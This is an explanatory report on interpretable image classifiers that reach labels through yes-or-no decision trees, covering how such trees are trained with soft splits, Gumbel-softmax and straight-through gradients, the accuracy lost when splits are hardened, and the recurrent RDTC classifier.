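# Image classifiers that decide through a sequence of yes-or-no decisions: training, accuracy and transparency

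## What is being built, and what it is compared with

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The accurate ones are neural networks, which compute the label from thousands of numbers that nobody has named. A decision tree is an older kind of classifier that reaches its label through a series of questions a person can follow. Researchers have tried to combine the two since the 1990s (Li, Song and colleagues, *A Survey of Neural Trees*, 2022). In the combination this report covers, a network processes the picture, and a short series of yes-or-no decisions based on the result leads to the label. Researchers hope to keep the network's accuracy while making the decisions as easy to follow as a tree's.

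Five collections of labelled pictures recur in the experiments:

- MNIST: 70,000 images of handwritten digits, ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 images of animals and vehicles, ten classes.
- ImageNet: 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them close relatives.
- CUB: 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 attributes such as "has black beak".
- AWA2: 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes such as "furry".

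The attributes are what make CUB and AWA2 useful for this subject, because they supply questions with a meaning.

### How a softmax classifier reaches a label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The image network passes that grid through many layers of multiplication and addition, with simple nonlinear steps between them, and produces a list of numbers called features. A ResNet-50, a common network of this type, produces 2,048 features. The last layer holds one weight per feature for every class. It computes the score for "cat" by multiplying each feature by its weight for "cat" and adding up the products, and it scores every other class the same way.

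The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For three classes it is

P(cat) = exp(s(cat)) / [exp(s(cat)) + exp(s(dog)) + exp(s(truck))],

where s(cat) is the score for "cat". The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the three probabilities sum to one. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the classifier answers "cat". Training nudges all the weights, in the last layer and in the layers before it, so that the right class gets a higher probability. A network of this sort is the softmax baseline, and its accuracy minus that of a binary-decision classifier built on the same image network and data is the accuracy cost.

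In a sense, the reason for the answer is visible, because the two points by which "cat" beat "dog" are a sum of 2,048 terms, one per feature. But the sum has no short summary. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) tested whether a few large terms determine the decision. Keeping only the ten most heavily weighted features reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 74.03% to 58.46%, and keeping only the other features reduced it to 55.22%. So neither group alone explains the model's decisions.

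They also tested whether people could read the layer. Each participant saw visualisations of five features the network used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and then picked which of three images the network would rate highest for that class. People were right 35.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, had offered an explanation for this kind of failure: networks rely on a very large number of weak statistical regularities, and the effect of one feature depends on the activity of all its neighbours. A single feature may also respond to several unrelated things.

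A sparser last layer is another remedy. Wong and colleagues refitted the last layer so that each class used only 20 to 30 features. Accuracy dropped to 72.24%, and people now guessed the network's choice 63.0% of the time. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) used only 5 features per class, from a pool of 50, and kept 97% to 100% of the baseline's accuracy on four benchmarks. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report keeping 99% with a successor that also arranges its few features into a shallow hierarchy for each image. These models still add up evidence, whereas a tree makes decisions in sequence. But they are a stricter test of a tree's readability than a dense layer of 2,048 features, which is easy to improve on.

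### Trees, paths and the two kinds of split

A decision tree consists of nodes, which each hold a test, and leaves, which each hold a class. Classification starts at the top node (the root) and follows the test results down to a leaf. In a tree for cat, dog and truck, the root tests whether the object is furry. If it is not, the path ends at the leaf "truck". If it is, a second node tests whether it has whiskers, and the path ends at "cat" if it does and "dog" if it does not. The decision path for a photograph of a dog therefore consists of "yes" for furry, "no" for whiskers, and the leaf "dog". The depth of a tree is the number of decisions on its longest path, which is two here.

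*Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions* (Alaniz and Akata, 2019) introduces its model with nearly this example. The tree sorts correctly only if the network answers "yes" for cats and "no" for dogs. Since dogs also have whiskers, those answers must track something other than whiskers. This is a toy example, but a trained model can have the same mismatch between question and answer without anyone noticing.

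For each test, the classifier computes a number from the features, often a weighted sum, and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. A hard split sends the image down exactly one branch, while a soft split sends it down both, with weights that sum to one. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) describes two ways to soften a threshold. A ramp rises in a straight line across a narrow band around the threshold and is exactly 0 or 1 outside it. A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that Frosst and Hinton use, never reaches 0 or 1, so every image keeps some weight on every branch. Both approach a hard split as the band narrows or the curve steepens.

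The weight that arrives at a leaf is the product of the weights along the path to it. Suppose the tree also has a bus class, so that "not furry" leads to a further question separating trucks from buses, and the image shows a closely shaved dog. The root gives "furry" only 45%. The whiskers node gives "dog" 95% of that, or about 43%. The image has no features that favor truck or bus, so the vehicle node divides the remaining 55% evenly and each gets 27.5%. Soft splits therefore choose "dog", which has the largest share, while hard splits would have chosen a vehicle. In the original three-class tree, soft splits would also have been wrong, because "truck" would have received the whole 55%. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) uses soft splits to recover from mistakes made early in the tree.

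The explanation for the rescued answer is odd, because the path to "dog" now begins with "furry: yes", a step that the model rated less likely than not. Even so, picking the best leaf is easier to follow than averaging the class probabilities of all leaves. Averaging gave marginally better accuracy in Frosst and Hinton's trees, but it makes every node contribute to the answer. In a full tree of depth 8, that is 255 nodes, against 8 on one path.

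Depth also makes a tree harder to read. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues call it debatable whether anyone can interpret a very deep tree. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, built a classifier that asks only questions with a clear meaning. On one task, sorting news items by topic, it needed about 199 questions on average, which is probably more than anyone would read.

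### Two parts, one of them readable

A classifier of this kind combines an image network, which turns pixels into features, with a sequence of decisions based on those features. Wan and colleagues replace only the last layer of an ordinary network with a decision tree. *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (Alaniz, Marcos and colleagues, 2019) describes a recurrent model in which the part that predicts the class receives only yes-or-no answers about the image.

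Only the decisions are readable by design. A reader can see that the picture counted as furry and what followed from that, but how the network got from pixels to "furry" is as obscure as anything in the softmax baseline, since the computation runs through the same kind of layers. Frosst and Hinton did without the image network on MNIST by letting each node test the raw pixels, so each test is a pattern that one can print and look at. This is reasonable for digits, but in photographs a dog may appear anywhere, at any size and in any light, so the raw pixels contain few consistent patterns to test.

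So nearly everyone keeps the image network. Alaniz and Akata first trained theirs as a softmax classifier on the same classes, then froze it and built their decisions on its features. After that training, one weighted sum of the features per class was enough to tell the classes apart. The network may therefore have identified the class before the first yes-or-no decision, and the path of decisions may record how the model looks up a result that the features already contain. Such a record could be accurate and still explain little about why the model classified a picture as a cat.

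The questions themselves can also be impossible to interpret. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show a tree for CUB whose tests a network learned from data, with sample photographs that the root sends left and right. The photographs in each group have no visible feature in common, so a path through the tree is a list of answers to questions that nobody can state. Such tests use free features, which are learned only because they help classification. Named features are severely restricted because each must match a human concept. The fifty animal classes in AWA2 can be divided into two groups in 2⁴⁹ − 1 ways, about 563 trillion, but the dataset has names for at most 85 of these divisions.

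### How many questions, and how often each must be right

Three yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most eight classes, and four can distinguish sixteen. For ten equally likely classes, the information-theoretic lower bound on the average number of questions is log₂(10), about 3.32. No tree reaches this bound exactly, because each path has a whole number of questions. The best tree starts with eight leaves at depth 3 and splits two of them, so six classes take three questions and four take four, an average of (6 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 10 = 3.4. Asking about the classes one by one ("is it a cat?", "is it a dog?") would take 5.4 questions on average.

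Short paths are good for the reader, but they leave no slack. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent, each class has a single leaf and nothing can be undone. A class at depth 3 then comes out right with probability p³ and a class at depth 4 with p⁴, so the accuracy of the whole tree is

0.6p³ + 0.4p⁴.

At p = 0.95 this is 84.0%. Alaniz and Akata give softmax baselines of 93.02% for CIFAR-10 and 99.28% for MNIST, which makes 93% and 99.3% natural targets. Reaching 93% takes p = 97.9%, or about one wrong answer in 47. Reaching 99.3% takes p = 99.79%, about one in 480. With more classes the same sum gets worse:

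| Dataset | Classes | Lower bound, log₂ | Best tree, average questions | Accuracy if p = 95% | p needed for 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.32 | 3.40 | 84.0% | 97.9% |
| AWA2 | 50 | 5.64 | 5.72 | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| CUB | 200 | 7.64 | 7.72 | 67.3% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 9.97 | 9.98 | 59.9% | 99.3% |

These calculations assume that the tree can split the classes in any way and that all classes are equally common. A tree restricted to named features will usually need longer paths, because there may be no named feature that splits the classes evenly.

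The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. A blurred or badly cropped photograph is likely to spoil several answers at once, which helps overall accuracy because the errors fall on fewer images. With 95% accuracy per answer, ten-class accuracy would be 95% if the errors on a path always occurred together and 83.0% if they never did. The 84.0% obtained by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the usual assumption, that answers are independent once the class is known, "largely inadequate" for most prediction tasks.

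The value of p also varies from node to node. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (September 2026), a study of text classification, tested a model that first chose a category and then a class within it. On one dataset, the model made 596 errors at the first choice and 65 at the second. On another dataset, TREC, most of its errors came at the second choice. Weighing all the branches, as soft splits do, corrected 106 of the 661 errors on the first dataset and made one correct answer wrong. The study used texts and choices with more than two options, so the numbers do not carry over to images, but the pattern probably does.

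An answer can fairly describe a photograph and still be wrong for the purpose of reaching the label. Alaniz and Akata's model made the same five decisions for two tigers from AWA2, and the next decision was about stripes. For one of them, a white tiger, the model decided "no stripes" and classified it as a lion. AWA2 assigns attributes to whole classes, so all tigers count as striped, even though "no stripes" may be a fair description of that photograph.

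A tree can reduce errors by using more questions than the minimum. If it took the majority answer from three versions of each question, accuracy would rise from 95% per answer to 99.3% per question, and ten-class accuracy would rise from 84.0% to 97.6%. The path would be three times as long, with about ten answers instead of 3.4. The gain depends heavily on the errors being independent, and three versions of a question put to the same image network may well go wrong on the same pictures.

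## Training a network to make hard yes-or-no decisions

A node in a hard tree computes a score a from the features and answers "yes" if the score is positive:

h(a) = 1 if a > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Training expresses the error of a prediction as a number called the loss, L, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that lowers it. For a weight w that contributes to the score, the chain rule gives

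dL/dw = (dL/dh) × (dh/da) × (da/dw).

The middle term, dh/da, is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Suppose the score for "furry" is −0.2 on a photograph of a dog, so the answer is "no". The answer is still "no" if the score changes slightly, to −0.19 or −0.21. Because this slope is zero, the whole product is zero, and neither the node nor the image network beneath it gets any correction, however bad the prediction was.

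Older tree algorithms avoid the problem because they do not use gradients. CART, the standard one, searches for the best split at the root, divides the training data accordingly, and repeats the search on each part. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, objects that each split is only locally optimal and that such a search does not fit into systems that learn by gradient descent. The second objection is more serious for images, because the search cannot improve the network that produces the features.

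### Soft routing

The obvious fix is a soft split, which weights the "yes" branch by the sigmoid σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). The sigmoid's slope is σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), which is 0.25 at the threshold and never zero. *Deep Neural Decision Forests* (2015) used soft splits to train trees and a convolutional network together, so that the network would learn features that make the routing less uncertain.

In symbols, the probability of reaching leaf ℓ is

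μ(ℓ) = product of σ(a) over the "yes" turns × product of (1 − σ(a)) over the "no" turns.

Each leaf holds a probability for every class, Q(ℓ, k), which training also adjusts. The tree's prediction for class k is the average over all leaves,

P(k) = Σ μ(ℓ) Q(ℓ, k),

and the loss is −log P(correct class).

In the small tree for cat, dog and truck, suppose a photograph of a dog gets 60% for "furry" at the root and 70% for "no whiskers" at the whiskers node, which leads to the dog leaf. The dog leaf then has a weight of 42%, the cat leaf 18% and the truck leaf 40%. If each leaf assigns 0.9 to its own class and 0.05 to each of the others, P(dog) is 0.42 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.05 = 0.407. P(dog) is 0.645 on the furry side of the tree and 0.05 on the other side. Raising the furry score therefore increases P(dog) at a rate of 0.24 × (0.645 − 0.05), or about 0.14, where 0.24 is the slope of the sigmoid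 at 60%. Training can use this rate to correct the image network.

Li and Cheng (2019), in *Visualizing the Decision-making Process in Deep Neural Decision Forest*, describe a training procedure that alternates between updating the network by gradient descent and updating the leaves by a separate rule. Their tree for MNIST and CIFAR-10 has depth 9, so 512 leaves contribute to every prediction. They consider such a model interpretable when only a few paths have most of the probability weight, and the sample images they traced mostly followed one path with high probability. One exception was a dog misclassified as a bird, for which the routing was uncertain.

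Training happened to produce this decisiveness, but the loss does not require it. A node can stay at 55% for a whole class of images as long as the weighted average of the leaves on both sides is a good prediction. The gradient is exact for this soft model, but a reader who follows a single path is looking at a different model.

### Frosst and Hinton's procedure

Frosst and Hinton changed the loss so that averaging helps less. They compare each leaf's own distribution with the target, and weight the result by the probability of reaching that leaf:

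L = −Σ μ(ℓ) Σ T(k) log Q(ℓ, k),

where T(k) is the target probability of class k. (The formula in their paper takes a further logarithm of the sum, which is undefined because the sum is negative. The version here follows their verbal description.) For the dog photograph, this loss is 1.78, compared with 0.90 for the averaged prediction. The difference comes from the 58% of the image that ends up in the cat and truck leaves, since a good prediction elsewhere can no longer make up for a bad leaf.

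Frosst and Hinton first train a larger, ordinary convolutional network, then train the tree on a blend of the true labels and that network's predicted probabilities. For a sloppy handwritten 3, the blend might be 85% "3" and 12% "8", which carries more information than the label alone. Trees need the extra information because their lower nodes receive only a small fraction of the training images and overfit easily. If unlabelled images are available, the larger network can label them too. On MNIST, training on blended targets closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the larger network.

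They also had to keep nodes from getting stuck. A node that sends nearly everything to one side sits on the flat part of the sigmoid, where the slope is close to zero, which brings back the original problem. So they add a penalty for lopsided nodes. If α is the average share that a node sends to the right, the penalty is

−λ [0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α)],

where λ sets its strength. It comes to 0.69λ for an even split and 2.31λ for a split of 99 to 1. Deep in the tree an uneven split can be correct, because a node may have only two classes left to separate and one may be more common. Frosst and Hinton therefore halve the penalty at each level. A further factor β inside the sigmoid, σ(βa), discourages very soft decisions.

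### Making the splits steeper during training

A multiplier of this kind can also grow during training. *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* (Hehn and Hamprecht, 2017) uses σ(γa), starting with γ = 1 and adding 0.1 after every pass through the training data. After 50 passes γ is 6, and a score of 0.5 sends 95% of an image down the "yes" branch, up from 62% at the start.

Making the sigmoid steeper shrinks the gradient for images far from the threshold. The slope is now γσ(γa)(1 − σ(γa)), and for an image with a score of 2 it falls from 0.105 at γ = 1 to about 0.00004 at γ = 6. These images stop influencing the node, even when they are on the wrong side of the threshold, so the tree has to learn the right coarse routing early, while the splits are still soft.

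Hehn and Hamprecht fit the tree by expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The expectation step asks which leaf probably produced the label of each training image, given the current tree:

r(ℓ) = μ(ℓ) Q(ℓ, y) / Σ μ(ℓ′) Q(ℓ′, y),

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over all leaves. For the dog photograph this gives 93% for the dog leaf, 5% for the truck leaf and 2% for the cat leaf. In the maximization step, each leaf's class probabilities become the average of the labels, weighted by r, and gradient descent adjusts the splits to send each image towards the leaves with high r. A simpler alternation, which sets the leaf probabilities by counting the images that hard splits would send there, gave equally accurate trees.

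They also build the starting tree node by node instead of at random. They first train the root alone with two temporary leaves, then divide the data with hard splits and replace the leaves with new nodes, which they train in the same way. This is similar to CART, except that each test can be a weighted sum of many features, which makes the tree "oblique". They train all nodes jointly with soft splits only once the tree is complete. As the splits become infinitely steep, the training objective becomes the weighted entropy of the leaves, a measure of how mixed the classes in each leaf are. Many classical tree algorithms minimise the same quantity one split at a time.

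At test time all splits are hard, and Hehn and Hamprecht report the hard tree's accuracies. Their figures therefore already include any loss of accuracy from hardening the splits.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, calls the final conversion "freezing". It gives a sigmoid temperature of 0.01 as an example, which corresponds to γ = 100. At that temperature, a score of 0.05 sends 99.3% of the weight one way. Only inputs very close to a threshold would still have mixed routing, so freezing such a tree should change few predictions.

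### Gumbel-softmax

Some decisions have more than two options. A classifier that chooses its next question from a list of 85 attributes can assign each attribute a probability, but it can ask about only one. Always choosing the most probable attribute during training would leave the others untried, so it helps to draw one at random. But a random draw, like a threshold, has no usable gradient.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known way of making the draw. For each option i with probability π(i), take a random number u(i) between 0 and 1 and turn it into the noise value g(i) = −log(−log u(i)). Then choose the option with the largest log π(i) + g(i). This selects every option exactly as often as its probability requires. All the randomness is in g, which does not depend on the weights, so the only obstacle left is the step of picking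 the largest value. Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax at temperature τ:

y(i) = exp[(log π(i) + g(i)) / τ] / Σ exp[(log π(j) + g(j)) / τ].

Here is one draw with three options:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Random number u | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Noise g | 0.087 | 1.031 | −0.476 |
| log π + g | −0.606 | −0.173 | −2.085 |
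| Output y at τ = 5 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.262 |
| Output y at τ = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 0.000 |

Option B wins this draw, although A is more probable. At the low temperature, the output is almost entirely B. At the high temperature, it is a blend of all three questions, which the finished classifier will never use.

A low temperature makes the gradient vary widely from draw to draw, so training becomes unstable or slow. The slope of y(B) with respect to its own log-probability is y(B)(1 − y(B)) / τ. At τ = 5 it cannot exceed 0.05, whatever the noise. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.13 for this draw, but it would be 2.5 if A and B had nearly tied and practically zero if B had won by a wide margin. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero. In some experiments they stopped at 0.5, and in others a constant temperature of 1 was good enough.

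With only two options, the Gumbel-softmax formula reduces to a soft split with noise added to the score, σ((a + noise) / τ). Alaniz and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax to choose the question in their recurrent model, but leave out the noise when the network answers it, because the answer for a given picture should not depend on chance.

### The straight-through estimator

Another approach keeps the threshold but ignores its gradient. In the forward pass, the node outputs exactly 0 or 1, and the rest of the classifier uses that output. In the backward pass, training replaces dh/da with 1, as if the node had output its score unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a lecture by Hinton and names it the straight-through estimator. A variant multiplies by the slope of the sigmoid instead of 1, but the plain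 version gave better results in the paper's experiments.

The hard model and the trained model now make the same decisions, so this method does not create a gap between them, but its gradient is incorrect. Suppose the root answers "no" to "furry" for the dog photograph, and the whiskers node would have sent the image to the dog leaf. If h is treated as continuous, P(dog) is 0.9h + 0.05(1 − h). At h = 0 the slope of the loss is −0.85 / 0.05 = −17, which implies that changing the answer to "yes" would lower the loss by 17. The change actually lowers it by 2.89, from 3.00 to 0.11, so the slope has the right sign but is too large by a factor of six. If the root had answered "yes", the slope at h = 1 would be −0.94, which is too small by a factor of three.

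This comparison also helps with a confusion about the name. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers use "straight-through" both for the crude substitution of a constant slope and for an estimator with a probabilistic derivation. In the probabilistic version the node answers "yes" at random with probability σ(a), and the true gradient of the average loss is

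σ(a)(1 − σ(a)) × [L(yes) − L(no)].

The estimator replaces the bracket, −2.89 in the example, with the slope dL/dh, which is −17 or −0.94 depending on the answer drawn.

The 2013 paper notes that the straight-through estimate has the right sign for a single layer of binary units, but not necessarily through several layers. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), a study of networks built from noisy physical components, shows how much this can matter. Test accuracy stayed below about 93% when the hidden layer used the plain straight-through estimator, but exceeded 98% when the hidden layer used a different estimator and only the output layer used straight-through. An ordinary decision tree is less exposed to this problem because all its tests read the same features and no answer passes through a second threshold. But a recurrent classifier,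 in which each answer helps select the next question, sends gradients through a chain of discrete steps.

The score function estimator, also called REINFORCE, gives gradients that are correct on average. It draws an answer, records the loss, and makes that answer more or less likely depending on the loss, without differentiating the threshold. But its estimates vary so much from draw to draw that learning is slow. *MuProp* (2015) describes straight-through as biased but low in variance, and proposes an unbiased estimator with reduced variance that did clearly better on some tasks.

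Jang and colleagues compared most of these methods on models that generate handwritten digits through 200 hidden yes-or-no variables. They tested every model with discrete values, on a measure where lower is better. Gumbel-softmax scored best, at 105.0, even though it was trained with soft values. MuProp scored 109.7, the score function 112.2 and plain straight-through 116.0. A version of Gumbel-softmax that uses discrete values going forward and the smooth gradient going back scored 111.5. On a second task, filling in the lower half of a digit, most of the methods differed little. Neither task is classification, so the ranking may not carry over, but the first result suggests that a mismatch between training and testing can do less harm than the drawbacks of the other methods.

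### Scoring the same model twice

To check whether the mismatch matters for a particular classifier, researchers can run the test images through the finished model twice with the same weights, once with soft splits and once with hard ones. The difference in accuracy is the soft-to-hard gap. They can also count how many images change their label, since two equally accurate versions may make mistakes on different images. If each version gets 93 out of 100 images right and they share no mistakes, 14 labels differ. A model that predicts from the most probable leaf needs a third run using that leaf, because it can lie off the path that hard splits follow.

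Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, made this comparison for Adaptive Neural Trees, a design from 2019 that puts small neural networks at the nodes. They trained ten soft trees per dataset and then hardened them. Apart from MNIST, the datasets are tables of numbers:

| Dataset | Soft accuracy | Hard accuracy | Gap | Standard deviation, soft | Standard deviation, hard |
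|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 68.81% | 68.81% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| MNIST | 98.14% | 98.14% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Pendigits | 96.36% | 95.58% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| Connect4 | 83.01% | 80.94% | 2.07 | 0.33 | 1.92 |
| Letter | 91.09% | 87.92% | 3.17 | 0.95 | 3.10 |
| SatImages | 88.15% | 83.73% | 4.42 | 0.58 | 13.53 |
| Segment | 96.32% | 91.83% | 4.49 | 1.12 | 12.74 |
| SensIT | 84.20% | 76.36% | 7.84 | 0.27 | 10.32 |

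The standard deviations are more worrying than the averages. The SatImages figures are roughly what one would see if nine of the ten trees lost nothing and the tenth fell to about 45%. Soft accuracy hardly varied between runs, so it can't be used to detect such a failure. The gap measured on one trained tree is therefore a poor guide to the gap on the next, and it should be measured in every training run. The zero gap on MNIST is not very reassuring, because those trees had only two decision nodes on average and the networks inside them did most of the classification.

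The same problem occurs in logic gate networks, where every unit must end up as one of sixteen logical operations, such as AND or OR. Each unit computes a weighted mixture of the operations during training, and only the most probable one afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (2025) combines Gumbel noise with straight-through gradients to reduce the accuracy lost in this switch on CIFAR-10. The paper argues that training with noise leads to parameters that still work well after small disturbances, such as replacing the mixture with a single operation. That reasoning should also apply to trees. If an image's score is close to a threshold, noise will flip the answer from one draw to the next, and the loss will usually be lower if the score moves away from the threshold.

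The model can also be hardened in stages, so that the soft parts can adapt to the hard ones. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that freezes a layer once its choices have stabilised. It proposes instead to fix each gate according to the predicted effect on the task. Hardening a gate can harm the result even if the gate strongly favours one operation, and the choice between two equally favoured operations may not affect the result. The equivalent for a tree would be to harden a node when few predictions depend on its softness.

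### Recent work on hard trees

Marton keeps all splits hard during training and uses a straight-through operator to adjust all the tree's parameters jointly. This improves on CART because an early split can still change in response to the splits below it. The trees are axis-aligned, so each node tests a single feature instead of a weighted sum. This could be useful when features have names, since "furry is above 0.5" is easier to understand than a weighted sum of 85 attributes. Marton developed the method mainly for tables of numbers and lists images among the areas where tree models struggle.

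For classification, Panda and colleagues avoid approximation entirely. Their method, DTSemNet, rewrites a hard tree as a small neural network with one output per leaf. Each node adds the size of its score, |a|, to every leaf except those that require the opposite answer. The leaf that the hard tree would select receives every node's contribution and every other leaf lacks at least one, so the selected leaf always has the highest total.

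Suppose the furry score is 0.4 and the whiskers score is −0.3, so the hard tree takes the "furry" and "no whiskers" branches and reaches "dog". The dog leaf gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The cat leaf gets only the furry contribution, 0.4. The truck leaf loses the furry contribution but keeps the 0.3 from the whiskers node, because that node is not on its path. If the furry score drops to −0.1, the truck leaf gets 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, the dog leaf 0.3 and the cat leaf 0. Truck now has the highest score, and the hard tree also outputs "truck".

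These totals change smoothly with the scores except for a kink at zero, so ordinary gradient descent can train them like the class scores of a softmax classifier. The highest total always belongs to the leaf the hard tree would choose, so the tree needs no hardening after training and has no gap between soft and hard versions. DTSemNet had an error of 3.9% on raw MNIST pixels, compared with 6% for an earlier method that uses straight-through gradients at every node, and took a similar time to train. It also fitted the training images better, which suggests that the gain comes from easier optimisation. But the two methods also represent the tree differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

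A cleaner test uses trees that predict a number instead of a class. To do this, DTSemNet still has to select one leaf and use its formula, and the selection has no gradient. Panda and colleagues built a "teacher" tree with known weights, copied it, and changed only the weights at the copy's root. Training the copy with straight-through gradients settled on the wrong weights, while blending the two best leaves moved the weights steadily towards the right ones. For real data, they start with the best four leaves and gradually reduce the number to one, so that the tree makes hard decisions by the end of training. On one dataset, this produced a tree that made substantial use of 20 leaves, compared with 8 for a tree trained with straight-through gradients.

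Panda and colleagues consider DTSemNet unsuitable for images because a tree that tests raw pixels would need too many leaves. A tree on top of an image network avoids this problem because it takes at most a few thousand features as input. DTSemNet also passes exact gradients back to its inputs, so it could in principle be used to train the image network as well, but Panda and colleagues did not test that combination.

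## A classifier that asks questions of an image network

In an ordinary tree every node has its own test, so each extra level doubles the number of tests to learn. Alaniz and colleagues avoid this with a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step and can therefore generate a tree of any depth. In their classifier, an image network processes the picture and produces a list of yes-or-no answers. A tree module then predicts the class without receiving the picture or its features. At each step it reads one answer from the list, updates its class probabilities, and uses the answers so far to choose which one to read next.

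The design is called RDTC, for "Recurrent Decision Tree via Communication", when the answers are free features, and aRDTC when training ties the answers to named attributes. In both versions, the decision path contains all the information about the picture that the tree module receives, so it is a complete account of how the tree module chose the label, but not of how the image network arrived at the answers.

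### One image through the loop

In the version with named attributes, the image network, a ResNet-152, computes features from an image, such as a photograph of a tiger from AWA2. A small two-layer network turns these features into 85 answers, one per attribute, and rounds each to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). All 85 answers are computed before the first question. To "ask" about stripes is to read the stripes entry, which is the same regardless of when or whether the classifier asks about it. In *MYOPIA* (2026), a benchmark in which a vision-language model moves down a fixed tree, each question is instead a new call to the model with the whole image.

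Step t of the loop then goes as follows:

1. A question module picks an attribute, c(t), on the basis of the hidden state h(t−1).
2. The tree module reads the answer d(t) for that attribute.
3. It records the answer in an explicit memory, M(t).
4. An LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, computes the next hidden state: h(t) = LSTM(h(t−1), M(t), c(t), d(t)).
5. A class module computes the probability of every class from M(t) alone.
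6. Classification stops if one class has more than 95%, or if the number of questions has reached a preset maximum.

The hidden state is a list of numbers that the LSTM carries from one step to the next. It starts out the same for every picture, so the first question is also the same, as at the root of a decision tree. On AWA2, the first question is whether the animal eats meat.

The memory is a table with one row per attribute and two columns, "no" and "yes". All 170 entries start at zero. When the answer to "meat eater" is yes, the entry in the "yes" column of that row becomes 1. With a single column, the class module could not tell an attribute the animal lacks from one that has not been asked about yet.

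In an example from Alaniz and Akata, the first six answers for a tiger are that it eats meat, hunts, stalks its prey, is strong, lives near bushes and has stripes, so the memory then contains six 1s. If the class module gives "tiger" a probability of 60% after five answers, with most of the rest on "lion", and 97% after the sixth, the path ends there because 97% is above the threshold. For the white tiger described earlier, the sixth answer moved the probability to "lion" instead.

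At least three of these six questions are about things a photograph may not show. A picture of a tiger lying in the grass does not show whether it eats meat, hunts or stalks. The image network can answer these questions correctly only by roughly identifying the animal and then giving the answers that are true of such animals. So "meat eater" appears in the path as a reason for "tiger", although the network probably derived "meat eater" from something close to "tiger". Alaniz and Akata point out that one could restrict the list to visible attributes if the explanations should refer only to those.

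The 95% in the stopping rule is the model's own estimate of how likely its label is to be right. If these estimates were accurate on new pictures, the model would correctly label at least 95% of the images that reach the threshold. RDTC's overall accuracy on CUB is 78.1%, so either many bird photographs reach the maximum number of questions without passing 95%, or the estimates are too high.

Alaniz and Akata's settings allow at most 4 questions on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10, but 30 on AWA2, 32 on CUB and 34 on ImageNet. The limits for these last three datasets are roughly three to five times the number of questions that the best possible trees need on average. The extra questions make the classifier less fragile than those trees. Several paths can lead to the same class, and the class module uses all the answers, so five later answers that fit a tiger can outweigh an early one that does not.

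### Why the loss covers every step

During training the loop always runs for the maximum number of steps, T. The loss for RDTC is the average over all of them,

L = (1/T) Σ −log P(t),

where P(t) is the probability of the correct class after t answers. The obvious alternative is to use only the last term, −log P(T), since the last prediction is the one that counts.

For example, suppose there are eight equally likely classes and T is 7. One classifier halves the remaining classes with each question, and another asks about the classes one by one. Both end up assigning 100% to the right class, so a loss on the last step is zero for both, and training with it does not favor either.

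| Answers so far | Average loss, halving | Average loss, one by one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the seven steps | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Halving gives a lower averaged loss because every step at which the classifier is still uncertain adds to the loss. Training therefore favours questions that settle the class early, and an image has a short path if the classifier's confidence passes 95% early.

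Alaniz and colleagues trained RDTC both ways on CUB and AWA2 and got the same final accuracy. With the loss on every step, the tree was more accurate when they cut it off early, and it needed fewer nodes to reach its best accuracy. When they increased T, accuracy rose to a plateau. Beyond that point the tree stopped growing too, because the 95% rule prunes whatever comes after a confident prediction. So T does not need careful tuning as long as it is large enough.

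The model also makes a prediction after every answer, so a user can choose a shallower tree after training and accept the lower accuracy. The soft trees of *Deep Neural Decision Forests* need retraining for each depth.

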